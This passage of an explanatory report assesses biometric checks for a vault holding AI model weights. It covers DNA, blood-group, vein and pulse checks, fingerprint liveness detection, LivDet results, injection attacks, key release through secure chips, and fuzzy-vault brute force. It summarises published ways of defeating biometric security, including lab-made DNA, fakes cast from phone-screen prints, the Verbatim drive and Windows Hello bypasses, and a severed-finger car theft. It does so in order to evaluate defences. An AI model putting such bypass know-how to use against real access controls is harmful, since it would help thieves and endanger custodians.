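### DNA from a drop of blood

A DNA check is by far the most distinctive of the four and also the slowest. Potomac Institute's *Authentication Using Biometrics* explains that forensic laboratories look at only about 20 sites in the genome, called short tandem repeats, where a short piece of DNA code repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Everybody has two copies of each site, one from each parent, so the profile is a list of about 20 pairs of repeat counts.

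The instrument first breaks open the white blood cells to extract their DNA, since mature red cells have none. It then makes millions of copies of the chosen sites and attaches fluorescent dyes to them. An electric field pulls the copies through a narrow channel of gel, where short pieces move faster than long ones. A laser at the end makes the dyes glow. The timing of each flash gives the length of the piece, and therefore the number of repeats. Software compares the list of repeat counts with the stored one.

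The chance that two unrelated people have the same profile comes from multiplying the chances of a match at each site, since the sites vary almost independently:

random match probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

If two strangers matched at each site one time in ten, a cautious round figure, multiplying across all 20 sites would give a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of a full match. Contamination or a swapped sample is far more likely than a chance match, so in practice sample handling limits the accuracy.

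Unlike a fingerprint scan, a clean DNA profile is the same each time it is taken, so a vault could in principle store only a hash of it, as websites do with passwords. Hashing would protect the profile if the stored template were stolen, but an attacker could still collect the custodian's DNA from cells left on objects such as coffee cups.

Rapid DNA machines do all these steps automatically. The FBI, which sets the rules for US police use of them, says the process takes one to two hours from a mouth swab. A machine that needs 90 minutes and handles one sample at a time would take four and a half hours to check a quorum of three custodians. The Potomac Institute concludes that DNA is too slow for most access control and notes that nobody mass-produces an affordable analyser. The delay could be acceptable for a vault that opens once a month, but not for a service that needs keys for new machines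 at all hours.

Police use mouth swabs because cheek cells carry the same DNA as blood. Using blood instead for a DNA check therefore adds a needle and an infection risk without making the result more distinctive.

### When the DNA is right and the person is wrong

A DNA test can show whose blood is in a sample but not who handed it over. An attacker who obtains a tube of the custodian's blood from a clinic, or the custodian's used plaster from a bin, has a sample that will match. A guard can prevent this by watching the blood being drawn, but the vault's security then depends on the guard as much as on the test.

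An attacker can also manufacture the blood sample. In *Authentication of Forensic DNA Samples* (2010), Frumkin and colleagues spun a woman's blood in a centrifuge to remove the white cells, and with them her DNA. They then added many copies of DNA from a man's hair. A leading American forensic laboratory analysed the blood and found the man's profile and no sign of a fake.

The researchers' other method is a greater threat to a vault because it needs no tissue from the victim. They built a library of DNA snippets covering the common variants at each forensic site, then imitated a person by mixing the snippets that matched that person's profile. About 425 snippets would be enough for any profile. A thief who stole the vault's DNA templates in readable form could therefore have a laboratory make blood that passes the test.

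Frumkin and colleagues also offered a defence, a laboratory test for small chemical tags that natural DNA carries and the copies lack. The researchers worked for a company that hoped to sell such a test, which gave it an interest in the problem, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat. The test adds time and can't catch someone who uses a stolen tube of real blood.

A DNA check can misidentify people even when there is no attacker. Identical twins, who come from about four in every 1,000 deliveries, have the same DNA profile, so a custodian's twin would pass. With only five custodians, the owner can ask whether any of them has one. A bone marrow transplant can also cause errors, because the donor's marrow makes blood cells with the donor's DNA. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 on Chris Long, an employee of a sheriff's department in Nevada. Three months after his transplant,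 all the DNA in his blood was that of his donor, a man in Germany. Four years later, swabs of his lips and cheeks contained both men's DNA. A vault that had enrolled Long's blood before the transplant would have rejected him afterwards, and one that enrolled him after his blood had changed would also have accepted the donor.

### Blood groups and other markers

A blood-group test takes a few minutes and costs very little. The tester mixes a drop of blood with antibodies that stick to particular molecules on red cells. If the molecules are there, the cells clump together. Two molecules, A and B, give the groups A, B, AB and O, and a third, the Rh factor, makes each group positive or negative. The Stanford Blood Center publishes these frequencies for the United States:

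| Group | Rh-positive | Rh-negative |
|---|---|---|
| O | 37.4% | 6.6% |
| A | 35.7% | 6.3% |
| B | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| AB | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Two random people are both O-positive with a probability of 0.374 × 0.374, or about 14%. Adding up the same product for all eight types gives the chance that they share a type:

0.374² + 0.066² + 0.357² + 0.063² + 0.085² + 0.015² + 0.034² + 0.006² ≈ 0.284

A random stranger passes a blood-type check 28% of the time, compared with 1 in 10²⁰ for a DNA profile. An attacker who learns the custodian's type, for example from a donor card or hospital record, can pass every time by sending someone who shares it. If the custodian is O-positive, more than a third of Americans would pass.

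Laboratories can test for dozens of other inherited molecules on red cells, which makes a chance match rarer, but a DNA profile from the same drop is far more distinctive. Most other chemicals in the blood, such as sugar and cholesterol, change with meals and illness, so they make poor templates. A blood-group test is useful here only for catching careless mistakes, which hospitals also use it for.

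### The four compared

| Check | Distinctiveness | Time | Cost | Repeatability | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veins | High in makers' tests, lower in independent ones | Seconds | Low to moderate | Good with clean hands | A modified camera can photograph them from 5 metres |
| Pulse waveform | Low: equal error rates of about 2–6% | Seconds | Under $50 for LSU's prototype | Poor from day to day | A face video reveals part of it |
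| DNA profile | Extremely high, except for identical twins | One to two hours | High | Almost exact, unless marrow changes | People shed it everywhere |
| Blood group | Very low: 28% of pairs share a type | Minutes | Very low | Almost exact, unless marrow changes | Medical records contain it |

An outside firm tested Fujitsu's PalmSecure vein scanner and found that the median attempt took 2.13 seconds, according to Thomasnet's *Fujitsu PalmSecure(TM) Technology Receives Certification from International Biometric Group*. Fujitsu publicised the test.

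None of these traits is secret, so each needs a card or hardware key alongside it, as a fingerprint does. Of the four, only vein patterns are both quick to read and reasonably distinctive. A vein reader also complements a fingerprint reader fairly well, because an attacker who lifts a print from a glass doesn't get the vein pattern.

### Needles and infection

A device that pricks several people's fingers can spread hepatitis B, hepatitis C and HIV. Hepatitis B is the main worry because the virus survives in dried blood for at least a week, so a surface that looks clean can still infect the next person. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has traced outbreaks in care homes to shared finger-prick devices and advises never using one on more than one person. A vault would need a new single-use lancet for each check, a container for used lancets, and a way to clean the instrument.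 US workplace rules require employers to offer a hepatitis B vaccine to staff whose work exposes them to blood.

Used lancets are also a security problem because each carries a fresh sample of a custodian's blood. The owner has to guard them until they are destroyed.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the law probably rules out DNA checks on employees. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids employers with 15 or more staff to request, require or buy employees' genetic information. It has a few exceptions, including one for forensic laboratories that need their own workers' DNA to detect contamination, but none for controlling access to a room, even if the employee consents.

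In 2015, a federal court held that GINA covered a DNA test that Atlas Logistics had used only for identification, even though the test revealed nothing about disease. Somebody had been leaving faeces in the company's warehouse in Georgia, and it asked two workers for cheek swabs to compare with the evidence, but neither matched. A jury awarded the two men $2.2 million, which a legal cap later reduced. A vault's DNA check would also be used to identify the person who provided the sample.

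Illinois has stricter laws. Its Genetic Information Privacy Act (GIPA) bars employers from requiring a genetic test as a condition of employment and lets workers sue for $2,500 per negligent violation, or $15,000 per reckless or intentional one. The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is easier to satisfy. It covers fingerprints and scans of hand geometry, and requires a company to publish a policy for deleting the data, explain in writing what it collects, and get a signed release before collecting it. An employer may make that release a condition of the job. The penalties are $1,000 per person for negligent violations and $5,000 for reckless or intentional ones. BIPA doesn't mention veins or the pulse, so it is unclear whether the law covers them, and a careful owner would get a release anyway.

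In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing genetic data, health data, and biometric data used to identify a person, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. A vault's owner could offer the custodian's role only to volunteers and make sure those who decline lose nothing. Some member states also have laws that allow biometric access control at work under certain conditions. The owner would still have to show that a less intrusive method wouldn't be enough, which is easier for a vein scan stored on the custodian's own card than for a database of DNA profiles.

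### Proposals and deployments

No AI developer has publicly described a system that guards model weights with any of these four checks. Elsewhere, the checks range from commercial products to written proposals.

Vein readers are the only blood-based identity checks in wide use for access control. Julian and starbug mention their use in computers, hospitals and cash machines, and Biometric Update reports that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used vein recognition at its new headquarters. *BioLocker* (Durak, Huguenin-Dumittan and Vaudenay, 2020) describes a system closer to a vault, built as a proof of concept for a hospital. Staff log in to desktop computers with a three-dimensional scan of their finger veins, and the system stores the biometric data separately from their names.

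LSU's pulse reader is a laboratory prototype, and the university is looking for a company to license it. The DNA lock exists only as a US patent application, *DNA Access Control System* (2024), which describes a chip that would take blood, saliva or other cells, produce a DNA profile, and unlock a door or computer if the profile matched. A patent application doesn't have to include a working device, and this one gives no test results.

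The Potomac Institute suggests a more modest role for DNA, checking a person's identity once, when they register another biometric for daily use. A vault's owner would test each custodian only at enrolment, so a slow test would no longer be a problem. The test would make it harder for a bribed administrator to enrol an impostor under a custodian's name, if the owner had a trustworthy earlier sample to compare with. But GINA has no exception for a single test either, so an American developer couldn't ask its own employees to take it.

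## Checking that the person is alive and present

A matching program measures how similar two readings are. It has no information about what produced the new one, so a rubber mould with the right ridges or a finger from the custodian's dead body, which Joshi and colleagues list as an attack, can score as well as the custodian's living finger. People have also made sensors read the residue of the last user's print by breathing on the surface, laying a water-filled plastic bag on it, or brushing it with graphite powder.

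Manufacturers of biometric readers add a liveness check. Standards call it presentation attack detection because an attacker presents something false to the sensor. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes how manufacturers responded to false fingers by making readers that also detect pores or a pulse.

### Signs of life

A liveness check can use extra hardware, such as a second light source, or software that looks for signs of a fake in the ordinary fingerprint image. Joshi and colleagues note that extra hardware costs more and may add a new weakness. The added cost hardly matters for a vault with one or two fingerprint readers, though it does for millions of phones.

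| Signal | What the reader measures | Imitations it catches | Imitations it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Small changes in light as blood enters the fingertip | Solid moulds, severed fingers | A thin film on a living finger, a device that imitates a heartbeat |
| Blood oxygen | How much red and infrared light the blood absorbs | The same, plus crude imitations of a pulse | A thin film on a living finger |
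| Sweat | Moisture spreading from the pores over a few seconds | Dry moulds, dead fingers | Fakes that release moisture in a similar pattern |
| Skin optics | How the finger scatters light of several colours | Paper prints, opaque rubber, some thin films | Films that scatter light much as skin does |
| Electrical properties | How well the finger conducts or stores charge | Dry rubber, paper | Gelatine, which contains water |
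| Temperature | The warmth of the surface | Cold moulds | Anything the attacker has warmed by hand |
| Response to a prompt | Whether the person follows an unpredictable instruction | Recordings, a single copied finger | A living attacker with enough copies |

The hardest imitation to detect is a thin, transparent copy of the custodian's print glued over the attacker's own fingertip. The finger underneath has a normal pulse, blood oxygen level and temperature, so the reader correctly detects a living person even though the print belongs to someone else. The reader therefore needs a surface test as well as a pulse sensor. A test of skin optics, for example, may detect the film if its material scatters light differently from skin.

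Measuring blood oxygen adds limited protection to a pulse check, because any living finger will pass, including the attacker's. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared light and less red light than blood that has given it up, so the reader measures the ratio between the changes in red and infrared light with each heartbeat. A flashing lamp that imitates a pulse will probably produce the wrong ratio.

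For a sweat check, the software compares several images of the same finger taken two or five seconds apart. Moisture from a living finger's pores gradually darkens the ridges between them. A custodian whose hands are very dry or freshly washed may fail. The same images can also show how the ridges stretch as the finger presses down, which helps tell skin from rubber because the two stretch differently. Temperature is the weakest signal in the table because the fingerprint reader has to accept a wide range. Healthy fingertips vary by ten degrees or more between a cold morning and a warm office.

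A random prompt helps against recordings and incomplete copies. Suppose a custodian enrols all ten fingers and the reader asks for three of them in random order. An attacker who has copied three fingers has a 1 in 120 chance of having the right ones. *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports on a conference where the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers described a similar check for face recognition. The system shows random shapes on a phone's screen and checks for their reflections in the user's eye. A faked video would have to reproduce each reflection in real time.

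Researchers are still adding signals to liveness tests. *A-Live* (2026) describes a test for the tiny involuntary movements of a hand holding a phone. The test wrongly accepted nine of 61,000 fake trials on Android phones and none of 40,000 on iPhones, while rejecting fewer than 0.5% of real users. These are the developers' own results. The system is meant to distinguish humans from automated or artificial input, so it isn't designed to detect a thief who is holding the phone.

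### Two ways to be wrong

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines an error rate for each kind of mistake:

APCER = fakes accepted as genuine ÷ fakes presented

BPCER = genuine readings rejected as fake ÷ genuine readings presented

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. They resemble the false match rate and false non-match rate, but they measure errors in telling a real person from a fake rather than one person from another. As with matching, the owner can lower one rate by accepting a rise in the other.

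The APCER needs a separate figure for each type of fake, because an attacker will use whichever type works best. In this invented test, a reader faces 1,000 fakes made from four materials:

| Material | Fakes presented | Fakes accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latex | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Wood glue | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Silicone | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Gelatine | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All together | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

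For a vault, the relevant APCER is the one for gelatine. An attacker who uses gelatine succeeds four times out of five, and would have a 96% chance of getting in within two tries if the tries were independent. The overall figure of 5% understates this risk, and it also depends on how many fakes of each type the laboratory makes. Another 1,000 latex fakes with the same 1% success rate would bring it down to 3% without any change to the reader.

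A low APCER doesn't guarantee a usable reader either. A reader that rejects everything has an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 100%.

### The LivDet competition

The best public evidence on fake fingerprints comes from LivDet, a competition held regularly since 2009 in which companies and universities submit detection software. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results of the 2025 edition, the latest listed on the University of Cagliari's competition page.

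The organisers used two optical scanners, a Green Bit and a Dermalog, and collected 1,750 readings of real fingers and about 4,600 of fakes on each. They made some fakes the traditional way, with the cooperation of the finger's owner, from latex, glue and the moulding product RProtec. They made the rest with ScreenSpoof, a method that needs much less cooperation. The attacker photographs a print left on a smartphone screen, turns the photo into a mould, and casts a fake from it. The organisers used latex and three other materials for the ScreenSpoof fakes.

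For the first time, the organisers supplied no training data. The entrants had to choose their own and declare it, which made it harder to tailor the software to the test. Only three systems entered the part for ordinary scanners, from the Brazilian university UNIFESP and the companies Dermalog and JIIOV Technology. Their results in the challenge that combined liveness with matching were:

| Result | UNIFESP | Dermalog | JIIOV |
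|---|---|---|---|
| Real fingers rejected as fake (BPCER) | 7.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| All fakes accepted as real (APCER) | 16.4% | 96.2% | 27.3% |
| Traditional fakes accepted as real | 8.5–14.8% | about 98% | 6.5–7.0% |
| ScreenSpoof fakes accepted as real | 14.1–28.2% | 93.0–95.3% | 46.5–49.3% |
| Fakes that passed both liveness and matching | 0.2% | 50.7% | 16.5% |
| Genuine users rejected by the whole system | 99.7% | 18.8% | 19.2% |

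The ranges show the difference between the two scanners. JIIOV had the best balance, but its 27.3% average combines an error rate of about 7% on traditional fakes with one of almost 50% on ScreenSpoof fakes. UNIFESP stopped nearly all the fakes only because its whole system rejected nearly everybody. Dermalog's poor figures may be due more to that challenge's setup than to its detector. In another challenge, its entry accepted only 1.2% to 3.3% of traditional fakes, though it still accepted 40% to 58% of the ScreenSpoof ones.

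A vault robber is unlikely to get a custodian to press a finger into moulding putty, but may well get hold of the custodian's phone. On the Green Bit scanner, 30% of ScreenSpoof fakes, which are made from fingerprints left on a phone screen, passed both of JIIOV's checks. If tries were independent, an attacker allowed three would have a 66% chance of getting in. Genuine users were rejected 19.2% of the time, and at that rate three custodians would all pass on the first try only 53% of the time.

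Orrù and colleagues conclude that detectors still don't generalise well to unknown attacks, a long-standing problem in this competition. *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detector Using Global-Local Model* (2024) reports that the best entry in 2015 classified 95.5% of images correctly and the best in 2017 had an average error of 4.56%, but that several studies found unfamiliar fakes could fool this type of software. Later competitions made the test harder. The tables in *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) show that in 2021, for example, entrants could train on latex and one other material, but were tested on fakes made from different materials. In 2025, the most accurate entry classified 89% of images correctly. The fakes differed from year to year, so the lower score doesn't mean the software got worse.

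The 2025 results also can't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. JIIOV and Dermalog both trained on data from the 2021 competition, whose test set included ScreenSpoof fakes in other materials, so they may have trained on such fakes. ScreenSpoof fakes may also be harder to detect. The competition's separate test on fingerprints photographed with phones provides a clearer example. Dermalog's program was right at least 95% of the time on three phone models in its training data, but it rejected 93% of real fingers on a Huawei phone it had not trained on.

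Chris Allgrove, the chief technology officer of a biometrics testing laboratory, is more optimistic. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), he calls presentation attack detection "fairly mature at this point and effective these days." He was talking mainly about remote identity checks. His laboratory also tests commercial products, while LivDet had only three entrants for ordinary scanners and tested only software that examines images. A reader that also measures pulse and skin optics might do considerably better. A vault's owner should still ask for the APCER for each material, and pay a laboratory to attack the reader with fakes made from fingerprints lifted from a phone or a glass, using materials the manufacturer doesn't know about beforehand.

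A guard can also look at the custodian's fingertips. Schneier attributes the success of the biometric gates at CIA headquarters to the armed guard who makes sure nobody is trying to fool them.

### False data behind the sensor

A liveness check at the sensor does not stop an attacker who replaces the data after the sensor captures it. Standards distinguish this injection attack from a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows a fake to the sensor. Chen and He carried out an injection attack with a circuit board placed between a phone's fingerprint sensor and its processor.

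The attacker might inject a recording of the custodian's real finger. Software that checks the image for rubber or paper will find none, because the recorded finger is genuine. Injection also lets the attacker alter individual pixels. Orrù and colleagues tested this by making small digital changes to images of fakes, without knowing how the detectors worked. For one ScreenSpoof material, JIIOV's system accepted 49% of the fakes before the changes and 79% after. The same changes made UNIFESP's system more likely to reject the fakes, so an attacker can't rely on them.

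Testing for injection is much newer than testing for fake fingers. ISO/IEC 30107 describes nine points of attack on a biometric system but covers only the first, the sensor. In November 2024, the European standards committee CEN published a technical specification for the second, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which iTeh Standards offers in preview. It distinguishes the method of injection, such as a modified camera or an intercepted data stream, from the false fingerprint or video being injected, and a system needs defences against both.

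An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), builds on the European text. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. In February 2026, however, Allgrove expected a mature standard to take almost two more years.

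Laboratories already test products against the European specification, and most of them are systems that check a face through a phone or webcam. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* describes a test in which a laboratory made 900 attempts to bypass a face-capture product from Idemia Public Security. None succeeded, and the product wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine users. A true success rate as high as about 1 in 300 could still produce no successes in 900 attempts. The result also doesn't apply to a fingerprint reader bolted to a vault.

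The specification also doesn't evaluate cryptographic protections, such as a sensor that encrypts and signs each reading, though these would help a vault most. A separate standard for the security evaluation of biometric systems, ISO/IEC (2025), doesn't cover communication channels either. A fingerprint reader could therefore do well under both while sending fingerprints over an unprotected cable. The vault's owner should require the sensor to sign each reading together with a fresh random number from the vault, so that the vault can reject a recording of an old reading.

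Guards don't remove this risk, because a guard watching the custodian's hand can't see what is travelling through the cable. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports a warning from the European Association for Biometrics that border control and other tightly secured sites resist fake fingers and faces better than most, but may be more exposed to injection as they rely more on digital connections.

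### The Malaysian car theft

In 2005, car thieves in Malaysia cut off part of a man's finger to get past a fingerprint lock. According to Rojas (2005), in *The downside to using a biometric car lock*, four men accosted K. Kumaran, an accountant, forced him to start his Mercedes S-class with his finger, tied him up in the back seat and drove off. When they later found that they couldn't restart the car without him, they cut off the end of his index finger with a machete and left him naked and bleeding by the road. The car was worth about $75,000 second-hand, according to *Carjackers swipe biometric Merc, plus owner's finger* (The Register, 2005).

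Somebody other than Mercedes may have fitted the fingerprint lock described in the press reports. A reader who commented on *Security Risks of Biometrics* (Schneier, 2005) believed that the company didn't offer fingerprint recognition.

A liveness check that measured pulse would probably have made the severed fingertip useless. But it could have saved Kumaran's finger only if the thieves had known about it and believed it worked. Otherwise they would have cut the finger off and discovered the problem afterwards. Another of Schneier's readers made this point at the time, adding that films had taught people that severed body parts fool security systems.

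Even thieves who know about the check may do something worse to the owner. The Register suggests that ruthless gangsters would take the owner to their workshop and then kill him, and that a frustrated robber might stab the victim. Schneier compares this to the rise in carjackings in countries such as Russia, where devices that prevented thieves from hot-wiring cars were common. The devices may have reduced total thefts, but they put drivers in more danger because confronting the driver became the easiest way to get the car.

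Kumaran's attackers needed his finger every time they started his car, while someone who steals a model's weights may need to open the vault only once. A severed finger is therefore less useful if the custodian is already at the reader. It might still tempt an attacker who can get into the building but can't bring a captive past the guards.

The owner should therefore announce the liveness check, on a sign at the reader and in any public description of the vault, but keep the exact signals and thresholds secret. Announcing the check gives an attacker a reason not to cut off the custodian's finger, and keeping the details secret makes a good fake harder to build. However, an attacker who knows the custodian must be alive may kidnap them instead. One crime isn't enough evidence to estimate how often attackers would do either.

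Better liveness sensors can't solve the remaining problem, which is coercion. When the thieves first made Kumaran start his car, his finger was still attached and warm and had a pulse, so it would have passed a liveness check. *Developing Coercion Detection Solutions for Biometric Security* (Matthew and Anderson, 2016) proposes also testing for signs of fear.

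## From accepted identity to released key

A fingerprint match is a decision that software makes. It can't decrypt anything by itself, so the vault's designer has to connect it to a 32-byte key. The sensor can send a yes-or-no signal to a lock that protects the key. A secure chip can do the matching itself and use the key only after a match. Or the vault can reconstruct the key from the fingerprint each time instead of storing it. The designs differ mainly in what an attacker gains by faking the "yes".

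### A signal to a lock

In the simplest design, the reader compares the finger with the template and, if they match, sends a message such as "open" over a wire to the lock. The lock can't check whether a match produced the message, so an attacker who reaches the wire can send the same message, regardless of the reader's false match rate or liveness check.

This may be good enough for a door, if the wire runs through the wall on the guarded side. It works poorly for encrypted data, because the key must be stored where the electronics can read it even when nobody has presented a finger.

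*SYSS-2022-014* (Deeg, 2022) describes a portable Verbatim hard drive with this weakness. The drive has a built-in fingerprint sensor and 256-bit encryption. One controller chip encrypts the data, and a separate one runs the sensor. Up to eight people can unlock the drive with a finger, and an administrator can use a password. Deeg, who works for the German security company SySS, found that the encrypting chip accepts a command that returns the current password and key material. The drive encrypts its commands, but with a fixed key that is also in the software Verbatim supplies to customers, so anyone holding the drive could unlock it at once. Deeg did not have to fool the fingerprint sensor, which may have worked perfectly.

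INCIBE's *CVE-2022-28387* (2022), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists a second Verbatim fingerprint drive with the same flaw. SySS reported the hard drive's flaw to Verbatim three times in February and March 2022 and knew of no fix when it published in June. In another advisory, SySS (2022) showed that the hard drive also accepted altered firmware with a correct checksum. A checksum is a short number that reveals accidental errors in a file, but anyone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new one.

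Before buying a biometric storage device, a vault's owner should ask where the key is when nobody is using the reader. If the device already has everything it needs to decrypt the data, the encryption won't stop an attacker who gains control of the electronics.

### A chip that matches and holds the key

A better design keeps the key in a secure chip that requires proof of a match. Microsoft's *Sensor requirements for secure biometrics* sets out such a scheme for Windows Hello, the feature that lets people log in to Windows with a face, fingerprint or PIN. The key is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside the computer. The scheme has four steps:

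1. When Windows first detects the sensor, it sets up a secret that the sensor and the TPM share.
2. At each login, the TPM issues a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The sensor compares the finger with the template in an isolated area. If they match, it calculates a short code, called an HMAC, from the nonce, the user's identity and the shared secret.
4. The TPM uses the key only if the code is correct. The code expires after a few seconds.

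The nonce rules out recordings of earlier logins. Malware that controls Windows can't calculate a valid code either, because it doesn't have the secret.

In 2023, the security company Blackwing Intelligence, with Microsoft's support, bypassed the fingerprint readers on all three laptops it tested, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Windows Hello Fingerprint Tech* explains that all three sensors compared fingerprints on their own chips, where malware on the laptop couldn't reach them. Microsoft had also designed a protocol to secure the link between sensor and computer, so that a compromised operating system couldn't use someone's keys when they weren't there.

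SC Media's *Windows Hello bypassed with laptop fingerprint sensor bugs* describes a different failure in each of the three laptops. Microsoft's own Surface didn't have the protocol switched on. Lenovo had replaced it with custom encryption, and an attacker could work out the key from the laptop's name and serial number. Dell used the protocol only under Windows, so an attacker could get around it by starting the laptop in Linux. The researchers thought the protocol itself was well designed but said manufacturers "seem to misunderstand some of the objectives".

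The laptops accepted a "yes" without reliable proof that the genuine sensor had just checked the enrolled finger, so none of this involved a matching error. Some newer fingerprint readers have better protection. According to Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security*, they hold a certificate from Microsoft to prove they are genuine, keep the templates inside the device, and encrypt the connection. The protection has to be on, and Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes a log entry that shows whether each sensor is using it. A vault should make an equivalent check and refuse to open if it fails.

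The templates need as much protection as the key. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) describes research funded mostly by Germany's federal office for information security. The researchers found that Windows encrypted its template database without using any secret from outside the computer. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore read and change the templates, and potentially log in as any enrolled user. An attacker who can replace the custodian's template with their own doesn't need to copy the custodian's finger.

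A vault should also link each match to a particular request. The code in Microsoft's scheme covers the nonce and the user's identity but not what the user wants to do. Malware could wait for a custodian's genuine match and use those few seconds to decrypt a different model. To prevent this, the sensor could include the exact request when it computes the code and show that request to the custodian on its own screen.

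### A key rebuilt from the finger

Both designs above store the key somewhere. A fuzzy extractor avoids this by deriving the same key from each reading of the finger, even though no two readings are identical. It relies on error correction, which also makes it possible to read scratched discs and noisy radio signals.

The software first turns the fingerprint into a fixed-length string of bits. In one method that Rane and colleagues describe, it counts the minutiae in randomly chosen boxes, defined by position and ridge direction. Each box gives a 1 if the count is above the typical value for that box and a 0 otherwise. Two readings of the same finger then differ in only a few bits.

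The simplest error-correcting code repeats each bit three times. This toy example uses it to protect the two-bit key 10. Combining two strings here means writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key, with each bit repeated three times | 111 000 |
| Reading at enrolment | 101 100 |
| The two combined, which the vault stores | 010 100 |
| New reading, with two bits wrong | 100 110 |
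| New reading combined with the stored string | 110 010 |
| Majority in each group of three | 1 0 |

The stored string is the helper data. The majority vote removes the two errors and gives the key. This version, a fuzzy commitment, recovers a key that the owner chose. A fuzzy extractor also writes the corrected key out again as 111 000, combines that with the helper data to get the exact enrolment reading, 101 100, and scrambles the reading into a key.

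The calculation outputs a key rather than a "yes" that an attacker could fake, and the wrong finger gives the wrong key. But the helper data reveals something about the finger. A thief who sees 010 in the first group knows that the enrolment reading was either 010 or its opposite, 101, which leaves one bit of uncertainty instead of three. Rane and colleagues point out that a thief who guesses between a string and its opposite gets half the bits right on average, the same as by guessing each bit at random, although all but one bit has leaked. They therefore measure leakage by how much uncertainty remains.

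That uncertainty is called entropy. A reading has m bits of entropy if an attacker's best single guess is right with a probability of 1 in 2ᵐ. If the reading is n bits long and the code carries k key bits, the standard guarantee is:

entropy left after the helper data leaks ≥ m − (n − k)

In the toy example, n is 6 and k is 2, so a thief learns up to four bits. Larger codes are more efficient but still reveal many bits. Suppose a fingerprint gives 255 bits, and 10% of them change from one reading to the next. A widely used code for 255-bit strings corrects up to 43 errors, which is enough for nearly every reading, but it carries only 45 key bits. Even if all 255 bits were unpredictable, the guarantee would be only 45 bits, and the vault needs 256. In the final scrambling, the designer has to give up about 40 more bits to prove that the key is within one part in a million of perfectly random.

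Real fingerprints are less random than that. If the 255 bits contained 100 bits of entropy, the formula would give 100 − 210 = −110. A negative result means that the mathematics no longer rules out a thief finding the key, though it doesn't prove that a thief could.

The false match rate sets a tighter limit. A thief who copies the helper data can try other people's fingerprints, or artificial ones, on their own computer, where no retry limit applies. If 1 stranger in 10,000 matches, the key has only about 13 bits of entropy against this attack.

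### Brute force against fuzzy vaults

A fuzzy vault is a file that still works when some fingerprint minutiae go missing between readings, others appear, or the software lists them in a different order. *Privacy Protection in Distributed Fingerprint-based Authentication* (Geng, Giannopoulou and Kabir-Querrec, 2019) uses one for a company whose staff enrol once and open doors in several buildings. The office computer can delete the template once it has made the file, and a cloud server stores only the file.

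To lock a key, the software uses it to set the coefficients of a polynomial, an equation whose graph is a curve. It converts the position of each minutia into a number x, calculates the height of the curve at x, and stores the point. Then it adds many false points, called chaff, that don't lie on the curve, and shuffles them together with the genuine ones. To unlock the file, the software picks the stored points closest to the minutiae in a new reading. Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and so on. With enough genuine points, the software can work out the curve, read off the key, and use a checksum to confirm that the key is right.

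The checks in Geng and colleagues' system take under three seconds on an ordinary computer. The researchers knew of no earlier use of fuzzy vaults in industry.

An attacker who steals the file can pick points at random and hope that all of them are genuine. In 2003, Clancy, Kiyavash and Lin designed a fingerprint vault with 313 points, of which about 38 were genuine, and 14 genuine points were enough to fix the curve. They estimated that breaking it would take 2⁶⁹ operations. The chance that 14 random points are all genuine is:

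(38/313) × (37/312) × … × (25/300) ≈ 1 in 77 trillion

Mihăilescu (2007), in *The Fuzzy Vault for Fingerprints Is Vulnerable to Brute Force Attack*, estimates that breaking the vault takes about 2⁵⁰ operations, about 500,000 times fewer than the designers' estimate of 2⁶⁹. At a billion operations a second, that is 13 days instead of nearly 19,000 years. A later design by Uludag and Jain uses 200 points, of which 25 are genuine and only eight are needed to unlock the vault. Mihăilescu estimates that breaking it takes 2³⁶ operations, or just over a minute at the same speed.

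The figure of 2⁵⁰ is rough. The paper's general formula allows for up to about 2⁵⁸ operations with the same settings, which would take one such computer nine years but a thousand of them less than four days.

Stronger settings would help, but the size of a fingertip limits them. Adding more chaff puts false points so close to genuine ones that a reading of the custodian's finger matches the wrong ones. Requiring more genuine points rejects more custodians, and Clancy and colleagues' design already had an error rate of 20% to 30%. Mihăilescu suggests using two fingers, which roughly squares the ratio between the work of breaking the file and the work of opening it properly. That would raise the ratio from about 2⁴⁴ to 2⁸⁸, which is a large improvement but still far short of 2²⁵⁶. Another suggestion is to use the ridge direction at each minutia as an extra puzzle.

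A fingerprint therefore can't supply a 256-bit key by itself. A vault's owner should have a secure chip generate and store a random key, and make a fingerprint match one of the conditions for using it. The owner can add a second random secret on the custodian's card, so that neither the chip nor the card is enough alone.

### When every check must pass

If a vault requires several checks, a stranger gets in only when every check wrongly accepts them, while a custodian gets in only when every check rightly does. If the errors are independent, the rates combine as follows:

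combined FMR = FMR₁ × FMR₂ × …

combined FNMR = 1 − (1 − FNMR₁) × (1 − FNMR₂) × …

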